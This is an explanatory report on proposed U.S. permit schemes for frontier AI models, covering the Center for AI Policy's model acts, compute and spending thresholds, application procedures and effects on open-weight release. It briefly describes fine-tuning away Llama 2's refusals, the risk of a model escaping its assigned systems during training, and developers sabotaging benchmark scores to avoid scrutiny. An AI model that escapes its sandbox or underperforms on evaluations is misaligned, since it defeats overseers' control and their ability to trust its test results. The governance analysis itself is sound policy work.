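# Permits for training, holding and deploying frontier AI models, and their effects on open-weight release

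## What the permits would cover and where the idea came from

A permit for an AI model is official permission a developer must get before doing something the law otherwise forbids. U.S. proposals for such permits cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time. The fullest proposals would require separate permits to train a model, to hold the file that contains it, and to make it available to users. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote the most detailed proposal in 2024 as model legislation, a finished bill that members of Congress could copy in whole or in part. It revised the bill in 2025. Congress enacted neither version.

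A company that runs its model on its own computers could in principle meet all of these proposals' requirements, but a company that publishes its model for anyone to download might not be able to, because of how models are made and distributed.

### From a training run to a user

Training starts with an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. Thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Developers measure the total computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The run produces a file of trained weights. A further round of training, called fine-tuning, then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

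The training run is the expensive part of building a model, and the weights file holds most of what that money bought. Anyone who has the weights can reconstruct the model without repeating the training, as Convergence Analysis (2024) explains in a primer on open models.

Dean W. Ball, a policy researcher who has worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has drafted a statute that lists the ways a finished model can reach users. The developer can release the weights for download, either alone or with the code and training data under a recognised open-source licence. It can also keep the weights and let people use the model through a website or programming interface, called hosted inference, or ship the model on a device.

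For permits, the important distinction is between hosting a model and releasing its weights. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, correct a fault quickly or withdraw the model altogether. Once others have the weights, the developer can do none of this, and they can remove the safeguards added by fine-tuning. Convergence Analysis cites an experiment in which Palisade Research, a safety group, trained away the refusals of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One of the experimenters put the cost at around $200 for even the largest version. Llama 2 was an early model, but the method requires only the weights and a few hundred examples.

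Training, possession and deployment can each have their own rule because a developer can do any one of them without the others. A laboratory may train a model and never release it, and a cloud company may hold and serve weights that somebody else trained. The dangers also differ. Before training, there is only a plan and a cluster of chips to examine, and nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do. Stored weights can leak or be stolen even if their owner never meant to sell access. At deployment, there is a finished model to examine, and the concern becomes what users will do with it.

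Publishing the weights removes these divisions. Everyone who downloads the file possesses it, can offer it as a service, and can train it further into a derivative model. An official who approves publication therefore approves every later holder and deployment in one decision. If the law also required each holder to have a permit, the developer would have to keep the file from anyone without one, which is impossible with a public download link.

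### What makes a rule a permit

Under a permit system, a developer cannot legally train, hold or deploy a frontier model until the authority agrees, however safe the model may turn out to be. Other kinds of regulation let the developer decide whether to go ahead and attach duties to that decision.

Registration requires a developer to tell the authority about a plan, but not to wait for an answer. The 2024 model act uses it for systems of medium concern. *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of that draft, lists what the developer of such a system would file before training: who is training it, the most computation they will use, its purpose, its scores on official benchmarks, and where it will be trained. Mowshowitz reasonably finds it odd to ask for the scores of a model that does not exist yet. The developer would then test the system every month. If it scored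 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop and report, because the system would now need a permit.

Reporting duties begin when an incident occurs. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give a cabinet secretary 180 days to write regulations specifying which models and companies must report incidents.

In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's work. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a bill of this kind, *The FRONTIER Act*, on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Under the bill, licensed independent bodies would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks and risk monitoring are adequate. Auditors would need a licence, but models would not. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* covers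 a House draft with the same kind of auditor and states explicitly that the scheme does not involve licensing or review before a model reaches the market, since private firms would do the auditing after training and no federal agency would hold a veto.

Liability works through the courts after someone has suffered harm. Faegre Drinker's *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025) describes a federal bill that would classify AI systems as products and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals sue developers and deployers.

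Proposals often combine these instruments, but a scheme includes a permit only if someone outside the company can refuse permission beforehand. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Developers could still operate without the certificate, so it is not a permit. The 2025 model act also relies on private auditors, but a federal office reads the audit and can withhold permission.

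### From Senate testimony to model legislation

The idea of licensing AI first reached a large audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences.

In July of that year, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, supplied much of the theory in a paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that abilities spread quickly once a model exists. These problems correspond fairly well to training a model, deploying it and holding its weights, but the paper does not propose a separate permit for each. It calls for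 safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and for some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option for the riskiest activities.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a one-page framework that called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. The framework leaves most details open, including whether a licence would apply to the company, the model or an activity such as training.

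The next step came from outside Congress in March 2024, when the consultancy Gladstone AI published a 284-page action plan commissioned by the State Department. One of the plan's "lines of effort" concerned a regulatory agency and a liability regime for advanced AI. On March 11, in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy presented the text of its bill as the counterpart to that part of the plan, but said it did not agree with every suggestion Gladstone made. The group formally launched the bill on April 9.

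A group of senators around Mitt Romney published a two-page framework the same month and turned it into a bill in December, but they limited it to misuse connected with weapons of mass destruction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the second Trump administration as later steering federal AI policy consistently and deliberately towards deregulation, and the Center's revised act of April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. But in June 2026 the same administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

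### Four permits in 2024, and at least one in 2025

The 2024 model act would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under a head whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The agency would sort systems into tiers of concern, and a developer of a high-concern system would need four permits, one more than the life of a model suggests, because the drafters also covered the hardware. According to thezvi, each permit is narrow:

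1. The hardware permit covers a particular collection of chips and machines. An owner who substantially adds to it must apply again.
2. The training permit covers one system with the features the developer declared. New features need a new permit.
3. The permit for model weights covers possession of one set of weights and no other.
4. The deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users. A substantial change to either sends the developer back to the agency.

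A grandfather clause would cover existing systems. For everything else, the draft would require a permit for each particular act involving a particular system, so a developer would never earn a general right to work at the frontier. The permits would be much more like building permits than a driving licence. Officials could reassess the risk whenever it might have changed, but developers would have to file applications routinely. That requirement bothers thezvi, although he strongly supports monitoring all four stages and requiring permits for dangerous models. He thinks the scheme could work if the agency approved trivial changes quickly and concentrated on significant ones, but he doubts that it would.

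Under the draft, a developer who trains a model after being denied a permit would commit a felony, with a sentence that thezvi gives as 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, carrying six months to a year. He points out that, perversely, a developer who never applies would risk less than one who applies, is rejected and goes ahead anyway. The draft would also impose strict civil liability on developers and give the President emergency powers to suspend permits and seize weights for up to a year before needing congressional approval.

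The revised act is narrower and would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. It centres on independent testing, in which outside auditors would have to certify that a system has adequate safeguards against catastrophe (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

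The deployment permit therefore survived in the 2025 act. The same announcement lists hardware under minimum standards. Data centres would have to meet rules on physical security, cybersecurity and the identity of their customers, and wholesalers who sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report. The Center mentions no permit to own the hardware, train a model or hold its weights. But the announcement is a summary, so the act may still contain those three permits, and the 2024 text remains the version to debate for them.

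### The case for checking first

Permits take time and money even when every applicant is careful, so their proponents have to show that acting after harm occurs is not good enough. The Center for AI Policy starts with the size of the possible harm. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) is concerned with events that could kill millions of people or cause civilisation to collapse: terrorists building biological weapons with a model's help, the international order breaking down into war, or a system escaping human oversight.

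Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued in the center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private companies lack sufficient incentive to deal with such risks, and that leading developers admit this. A year later, he added that the law lets a company deploy any model, however dangerous, and that this is tolerable only if every frontier developer behaves responsibly every time.

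The last step in the argument for permits is that if the harm would be irreversible, the check has to come before a company acts. Courts can award damages after an ordinary accident, and the prospect of paying them makes companies careful. But if an accident killed millions of people, no court could restore those lives and no company could pay for them.

Much of this depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The Center cites large surveys of leading computer scientists as proof that the risks are real, but surveys can establish only that many researchers take the risks seriously. Thezvi concedes that the case depends on this likelihood, writing that anyone who thinks future frontier models carry little catastrophic risk should oppose every version of the bill.

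The argument also assumes that somebody can recognise a dangerous model in advance. Otherwise a permit office would delay harmless models and approve some harmful ones. Passing a law would not create that ability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) marks up OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and finds that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. An agency that could refuse permits would need those evaluations at least as much.

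Ball (2025), written with a co-author for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the position of opponents who would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, so that developers can experiment without burdensome licensing. This approach is attractive where the user is identifiable and within the law's reach, such as a bank or a hospital. It does much less to stop an anonymous person who has downloaded a model and plans to make a pathogen, which is the case the Center cares about.

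Even if one grants the premises, irreversibility is a stronger argument for some of the permits than for others. A developer can halt a training run and delete the weights, so harm from training is irreversible only if the weights get out. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, so the case for prior approval rests on what users could do before then. But no one can recall published weights. The 2024 act was evidently written with this in mind, with instructions for officials to weigh the risk that an open model might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proved dangerous against the benefits of open and collaborative development.

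## Which models need a permit and how an application is decided

A permit law must specify which developers have to apply, because officials can weigh the risk of a release only if the developer has to come to them first. Nobody can measure the danger of a model before it exists, so drafters use measurable proxies that they hope correlate with danger. These have included the computation used in training, the money spent on training, the model's test scores, and the developer's size. Many laws combine two of these, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal overview, finds that the formulas differ between jurisdictions.

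### Where the model acts draw the line

The 2024 model act first sorts systems by training compute. According to thezvi, a system whose final training run took less than 10^24 FLOP would start out as low concern, and its developer would presumably have no obligations to the agency. From 10^24 FLOP upwards, the system would be of medium concern, and its developer would have to register it, test it monthly, and stop if it reached 80 percent on any listed benchmark. The permit requirement starts at high concern, for which the draft sets no FLOP figure. A system is of high concern if it has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier of AI development.

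The draft also provides for a higher tier of "extremely high-concern" systems. The agency would have 12 months to define them and 30 months to write the conditions for deploying them. The draft suggests that the agency consider factors such as whether there is mathematical proof that a system is robustly aligned (reliably does what its developers intend) and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Thezvi expects no such system to pass for now, so in practice the tier would be a ban, with the agency setting the threshold later.

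Under this act, a developer's duty to test depends on a FLOP count, and whether it needs permission depends mostly on test results. This makes sense because a developer can calculate the FLOP count before training but can't yet know the model's abilities. The weakness is the phrase about the frontier, since the frontier moves and a model can drop out of the tier without losing any of its abilities. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Trump administration's voluntary framework of August 2026 similarly covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced. The think tank adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it. A developer just behind the leaders would have to guess whether its models are covered.

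The 2025 model act would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as those who make narrow AI with limited applications. The Center for AI Policy describes it as applying only to the largest general-purpose systems. The group's announcement does not specify what period the $1 billion covers or whether it must be spent on one model. This matters a good deal because several companies might spend that much on training over a few years, but very few would spend it on a single run.

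Other laws and bills on frontier AI do not require permits, but a future permit law would probably reuse their tests. CSIS compared these tests as of June 2026. The EU's AI Act imposes basic duties from 10^23 FLOP and heavier ones from 10^25. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost at least $100 million in computing. Its successor, S.B. 53, combines 10^26 FLOP with developer revenue of at least $500 million a year, and New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same two thresholds. A Michigan bill has no FLOP threshold and instead covers a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million for all its models in the previous 12 months.

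A test without a numerical threshold can be far too broad. A licensing bill in the New York State Legislature defines an advanced AI system as software that autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence, which includes a chess program. The bill therefore has to rely on a second category, "high-risk" systems, to determine which systems need a license.

### One model under all the tests

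An example shows how far apart these lines are. Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. When the model reads a token, it uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more operations per active parameter. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

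Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The run takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Assume for illustration that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The run then needs about 4.2 million chip-hours and costs a little over $8 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

| Rule | Line | The example model |
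|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 FLOP | In, 60 times over |
| 2024 model act, medium concern | 10^24 FLOP | In, six times over |
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Out, at 60 percent of the line, unless the Office designates it |
| S.B. 53 and the final RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Out, at 6 percent of the FLOP line |
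| Michigan bill | $5 million on the model and $100 million on all models in a year | In, if the company is large enough |
| 2025 model act | $1 billion on training | Out, unless the company spends that much, and probably even then |

Under the 2024 act, this company would need permits only if test results or closeness to the frontier moved its model up a tier. Thezvi thinks the 10^24 threshold should have been higher.

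With the same number of active parameters, the company would need over 33 trillion tokens to cross 10^25 and over 330 trillion to cross 10^26. A law with a 10^26 threshold would therefore not cover a class of medium-sized open-weight models. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Neither Anthropic's Mythos nor GPT-5.6, the models that led the government to intervene that summer, is among those three. Epoch works from estimates, and developers seldom publish the figures, so both models could still be above the threshold. An agency would have to get the figure from the developer and check it.

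Dollar and FLOP thresholds also diverge as computing gets cheaper. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $70 million and is no longer covered by a rule like S.B. 1047's, which applied only to models above both a FLOP threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. Dean W. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the cost threshold was added by amendment to keep the bill from spreading to ordinary models as costs fell. It would have done that, but it would also have exempted models just as capable as those the bill covered at higher prices.

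### What training compute leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to more than the specific number. They accept that the law routinely uses proxies, and that the supporters of 10^26 meant it as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. But no research finding singles out models trained with that much compute as likely to be catastrophic, and they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability every year.

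One reason is efficiency. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given ability, and this happens four times. An ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 6 × 10^24, the same amount as the example model, but the number in the statute would still be 10^26.

Another reason is that a small amount of well-chosen training after the first, long phase can add a lot of ability while barely raising the compute total. In September 2024, around the time of the S.B. 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at problems) to reason before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside the bill. Industry observers in 2025 put this later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many expected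 its share to grow. If it made up 20 percent in the example, the total would rise to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the EU's upper threshold.

Some of a model's ability comes from the computation used to run it after training. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time to work on each question, and several small models working in parallel may match a large one. A developer that hosts its model can limit both the running time and the number of copies, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose these for themselves. No figure fixed on the day of release can therefore account for this added ability in an open-weight model.

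Even a legislature that accepts training compute as its measure has to define it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the difficulties. Does a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point count twice? If a deployed model keeps learning, does its ordinary operation count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, is the next model, built on that design with less compute, covered too? They also ask about synthetic data, which is text that one model writes in order to train another. If a larger model with 500 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of the example's 20 trillion training tokens, it used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, since generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. Counting that compute would raise the total from 6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's upper threshold, even though the weights would be the same.

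When the count depends this much on the method used, companies have a reason to choose a method that keeps them below the permit threshold, and officials have a reason to audit their figures. Both activities cost money without making anyone safer. States could also count differently, so a model might need a permit in one state but not in another.

Drafters can close some of these gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Obernolte's audit bill, counts the computation for the original run together with that for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so a developer could not escape coverage by splitting one large run into several small ones. The 2024 act's phrase "final training run" looks easier to exploit, since a developer might present a short last stage as the final run.

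The other remedy is to revise the number. In comments on the draft of California's frontier AI report, LawAI, a legal research group, said that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and that without it a law will soon stop covering what it was meant to cover. But drafters have tended to allow revision in only one direction. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, officials would review the thresholds every two years and could only raise them. Raising them keeps harmless models from being covered as computing gets cheaper, but does nothing about small models that become dangerous. The 2024 act leans toward tightening. The head of the agency would review the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year and fix any that were inadequate, but thezvi objects that the review should also remove thresholds that are no longer necessary. He is right, and officials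 should likewise be able to lower the thresholds in the House bill.

The EU lets the AI Office designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. CSIS reports that California considered and dropped a slower version, which would have required the attorney general to go back to the legislature. Designation is the best fix available when a developer hosts its model, because the duties can start on the day an official notices the problem, but it comes too late for weights that have already been published.

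### Testing for ability directly

It is hard to base a permit requirement directly on a model's abilities rather than on proxies for them. Dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers still disagree about which test results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them.

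This last point is a stronger objection to a law that relies on developers to report what they happen to find than to the 2024 act, which makes monthly tests compulsory. The draft would also make it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny, which thezvi thinks should be a felony because it is at least as bad as lying on an application. The list of benchmarks remains a problem, because developers have no reason to look for dangers that are not on it, and somebody has to keep replacing tests that every new model passes.

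ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes combining compute thresholds with benchmarks of general intelligence, which is close to the 2024 act's structure. The combination is better than either measure alone. An agency can use compute to decide where to look before there is anything to test, then use the tests to exempt large but harmless models. It would still miss a small model that nobody thought to test.

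### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a developer's spending rather than on a description of its models. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they take no position on how strict the duties should be.

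They argue that rules defined by firm need less revision than rules defined by model, because five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and those firms change slowly while their models change every few months. Legislators without technical training can also follow changes among the firms. They add that some of the worst risks are not tied to a particular model, such as a company failing to guard a valuable training method, hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolishing an internal check. They cite banking as a precedent. American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a pill usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

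The banking comparison fits hosted models much better than open-weight models, because a published weights file is much more like a pill than a bank account.

The other difficulty is that a $1 billion threshold exempts small companies whatever their models can do. A start-up that trained the example model for $8 million would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the exemption of small firms an advantage, because it spares them expense and reserves scarce government expertise for the largest developers. This holds as long as dangerous abilities stay expensive to develop, but efficiency gains and distillation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite against compute thresholds, are reasons to doubt that they will. LawAI prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds, because they provide a clear and verifiable bar that correlates with risk.

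The 2025 model act would use spending to decide which developers the law covers, and would still require them to get a permit before releasing a system. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company counts as a large developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, over 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the thresholds by splitting into smaller companies.

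### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Open-weight release makes it easy for outsiders to produce derivative models, and coverage rules differ widely in how they treat them. According to CSIS, S.B. 1047 would have covered someone else's fine-tuned version only if the further training cost at least $10 million. Nearly everyone who adapts an open model spends far less than that.

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives counts all the computation used to train a model, including training done by earlier developers. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a graduate student fine-tunes it over a weekend. The student's version contains more than 10^26 FLOP of training, nearly all of it done by the company, but read literally, the definition may make the student the developer of a frontier model. Most of the bill's duties would not apply to the student, because they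 are limited to companies that spend a billion dollars. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the same literal reading, a permit law with this definition would require the student to get a permit.

Distillation causes the reverse problem, because the copy can be cheap to train and its FLOP count doesn't include the original's. New York tried to address this in the RAISE Act. The State Senate's early text defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. According to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version the legislature passed that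 year set the thresholds for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and $100 million, with a separate test for derived models. CSIS puts the threshold in that test at $5 million of computing and thinks legislators added it because of the Chinese company DeepSeek and its cheap R1 model.

Under that rule, the $8 million example model is covered if its developer distilled it from a frontier model but exempt if the developer reached the same abilities independently. An official could tell which happened only by inspecting the training data. A developer could also have the larger model grade the smaller one's attempts, which is reinforcement learning and arguably not "supervised learning". New York removed the reference to distillation from the final law, and CSIS suspects that legislators saw that other techniques could produce small, powerful models.

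### What happens to an application

Suppose the example model scores above 80 percent on a listed benchmark in its third monthly test. Under the 2024 act, the company must stop training, report the result and apply for permits. It already holds the model's weights, which now need a separate permit that it does not yet have.

Thezvi describes a fast-track application form of less than two pages, with a list of the uses that should qualify: self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather and economic forecasting, search engines, mineral prospecting and image generators. He is comfortable with the start of the list and less so with the end. He objects that the form is based on the applicant's planned use, while the danger depends on what the underlying system can do. Jules Robins, a reader who went through the bill at his invitation, saw a similar loophole, where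 a developer trains a powerful model for a narrow task that happens to require broad abilities. The example model would not qualify for the fast track because it is general-purpose.

The company might not have to pay a fee. The draft provides for application fees but names no amounts, and it exempts research, fast-track applications and open-source systems, with support for small businesses. The open-source exemption is a small concession to open developers. Thezvi remarks that a fee large enough to matter would be outrageous, and if fees are as low as he thinks they should be, the exemption saves developers little.

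The agency would then score the application using rubrics, with different ones for permits to run hardware, train, hold weights or deploy. It would update the rubrics at least yearly, but the draft does not set a passing score. For every permit, the agency would consider the applicant's plan for liability insurance or another way of covering the risk, its plan for detecting and reporting incidents, its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and its resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. The agency could require outside audits, attempts to break into the applicant's systems, limits on computing, watermarks or insurance, and would have to explain why it left out any listed precaution. The draft forbids automatic approval or rejection of open-source frontier systems, so officials would have to go through all the rubrics for them.

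The head of the agency appoints a pool of human "AI judges", and the agency draws three at random to decide each application. Private technical evaluators help the three judges, who have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A company that loses can appeal to a board with fixed membership, which may consider the whole matter afresh, and then to the courts.

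Thezvi thinks this is backwards, because the developer gets several chances even though the worst error here is to approve a dangerous model. Criminal law gives defendants several chances because convicting the innocent is the error it is most meant to avoid. He would prefer easier conditions and fewer appeals. But Robins noticed that a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough, so not all appeals would favour the developer.

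The felonies would include training after a refusal, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, knowingly making false statements in an application and failing to obey an emergency order. Submitting a knowingly incomplete or misleading application would be a misdemeanour, though thezvi is not sure how a court would distinguish that from a false one. The knowledge requirement gives some protection to an engineer who makes an honest mistake. The House bill relies mainly on civil penalties, which Rep. Trahan's office puts at up to $1 million per violation per day for failures of reporting or verification, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. Wilful defiance would also bring criminal liability.

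### Delay, discretion and capture

The 60-day limit applies to each decision separately. A developer that had to wait for each of its four permits before seeking the next could spend 240 days on first decisions alone, before any appeal. Applying for permits at the same time would shorten this, and nothing obvious prevents a company from doing so for training a model and holding its weights. But every new feature or substantial change requires another application. The draft also allows for the agency lacking the capacity to meet its deadline, which thezvi finds too relaxed. It is therefore crucial whether a missed deadline counts as refusal or approval. Refusal would mean that an understaffed agency could in effect impose a moratorium Congress never voted for, while approval would make the most complicated applications the most likely to pass unread.

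The agency would be hard to staff. The draft would let it hire faster and pay 150 percent of base pay in many posts. It would also bar anyone who has worked at a frontier laboratory within the past three years from senior positions, forbid senior officials to own AI stocks, and ban them from lobbying for three years after they leave. These rules are meant to prevent capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, but they also exclude many of the people who know most about training a frontier model. Thezvi worries about both capture and the loss of expertise, and does not claim to know how to balance them.

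Thezvi worries more about the scoring, because an applicant who satisfies every written requirement still has no right to a permit, and officials may mark it down for its reputation. He thinks this could lead to denying Elon Musk a permit or locking out newcomers. The text gives some support to the fear about newcomers. A company that has never trained a frontier model cannot have shown that it can forecast the abilities of one, and it has no reputation in the field. Established laboratories would start ahead on both counts, without bribing or even meeting any officials. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, now dead, said that new requirements should not bar new entrants. As far as thezvi's reading shows, the 2024 model act has no comparable safeguard beyond its fee exemptions and its help for small business.

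Thezvi dislikes giving officials discretion over permits, but he doubts that the usual remedy for favouritism, granting a permit to everyone who meets fixed rules, would work here. A laboratory determined to get around a technical rule will usually find a way with its lawyers' help. If officials could not consider whether a laboratory was acting in bad faith, the rules would have to be much stricter for everyone to stop such evasion, and some tricks would still work. Disputes over how to count training compute suggest that he is right about gaming, since a company that could move its total across 10^25 by reclassifying synthetic data could also find ways to satisfy a checklist on paper.

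This justifies some discretion, but less than the act gives officials. They need judgement to decide whether a safety plan will work on an unfamiliar system, but not whether a company has insurance or whether its data centre keeps intruders out. thezvi himself wants more hard requirements in the text and fewer points. Reputation is the hardest factor to defend. An agency could instead use an applicant's record of broken permit conditions, which the applicant can see and dispute, and which doesn't put newcomers at a disadvantage.

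Drawing the judges at random makes it harder to arrange a friendly panel, but it does not protect against the person who appoints the whole pool and oversees the rubrics. It also adds luck, since two similar applications may go to panels with different views. ControlAI would put a commission of several members with staggered terms at the top of the agency, so that no single appointment would change its direction. That would help with political favouritism but would do little about the influence of an industry that all the commissioners depend on for information.

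A size threshold weakens the capture objection more than any of these measures. The 2025 act would exempt everyone who spends less than $1 billion, so the burden would fall on the companies with the most influence in Washington, and most newcomers would never deal with the agency. However, companies approaching the threshold would face the whole procedure for the first time just as they became serious competitors. The exemption would also miss cheap, capable models that a compute or capability test might catch.

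Under the House bill, developers would not apply for permission, so officials could not favour some applicants over others. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the government would have to justify the order at a hearing. Delay or doubt would therefore leave a model unrestricted, whereas under a permit law it would keep the developer from proceeding. This is tolerable for a hosted model, because a late order would still stop further use.

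An order that comes after a model's weights are published stops very little, and the 2024 act's procedure has a similar flaw. The official who may challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough needs time to do so. If the panel approves the example model in the morning and the company publishes the weights that afternoon, even a successful challenge would come too late. The act would need a waiting period between approval and publication, long enough for someone to object.

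## The permit to train a model

A developer would apply for a permit to train a high-concern system under the 2024 model act before the model existed. According to thezvi, the agency would score a budget, a forecast and several plans for what to do if the forecast is wrong.

### What the developer would declare

The budget is the easiest part. The developer would state the maximum computation the run will use, with a timeframe and a schedule. For the previous section's example model, that would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP over about 87 days on 2,000 chips. Officials could check both figures against the chips the company owns or rents.

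The act requires monthly tests of medium-concern systems, but on 20,000 chips the same run would finish in under nine days, before the first test fell due. Requiring tests at fixed shares of the compute budget would ensure that even fast runs are tested before they finish.

Next, the developer would specify the maximum capabilities it intends the model to have and explain why such a model would be safe. Hardly any developer intends to build a model that helps make a pathogen, so officials would learn little from a statement of intentions alone. A useful statement would list the dangerous abilities and a ceiling for each, such as a score on a test of laboratory skills.

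The developer would also need a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, which officials could compare with the results. If the results differ from the theory, the developer would follow a plan it had filed in advance. That plan would include telling the government about the anomaly and could include a full halt in training. Another plan would set out who in the company and in government receives which information, and when.

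Some leading developers have made similar promises voluntarily. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were insufficient. The policies typically scheduled evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But a company can rewrite its own policy, whereas knowingly breaking a permit condition would be a felony under the 2024 act.

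If the example company halted training and kept its 2,000 chips idle during a 60-day decision, at $2 an hour each, it would pay almost $5.8 million, over two-thirds of the cost of the whole run. That gives it a reason to forecast high, so that no result counts as an anomaly. But it must also explain why the maximum it declares is safe, and a higher maximum is harder to defend. For this to discourage high forecasts, officials would have to score the forecast and the explanation together.

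The remaining items concern security during the run. They are protection against the model escaping and a plan for detecting attempts at unauthorised access. Escape is a concern because developers now train models to write and run code on real computers, and a model with that access might reach systems its developer did not assign to it.

Thezvi is impressed that the drafters included all this, though here too he would prefer more fixed requirements and fewer points. Fixed requirements would work for the budget, the notification plan and intruder detection, which an official can check, but not for the theory of capabilities, because researchers have no agreed standard for a good one.

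### Whether anyone can predict capabilities

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) takes the more hopeful view of prediction, at least for the recent past. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to smaller runs and use them to estimate how a larger run will turn out. According to the paper, these laws roughly predict a given run's capabilities, so regulators can anticipate approximately what kind of advance is coming.

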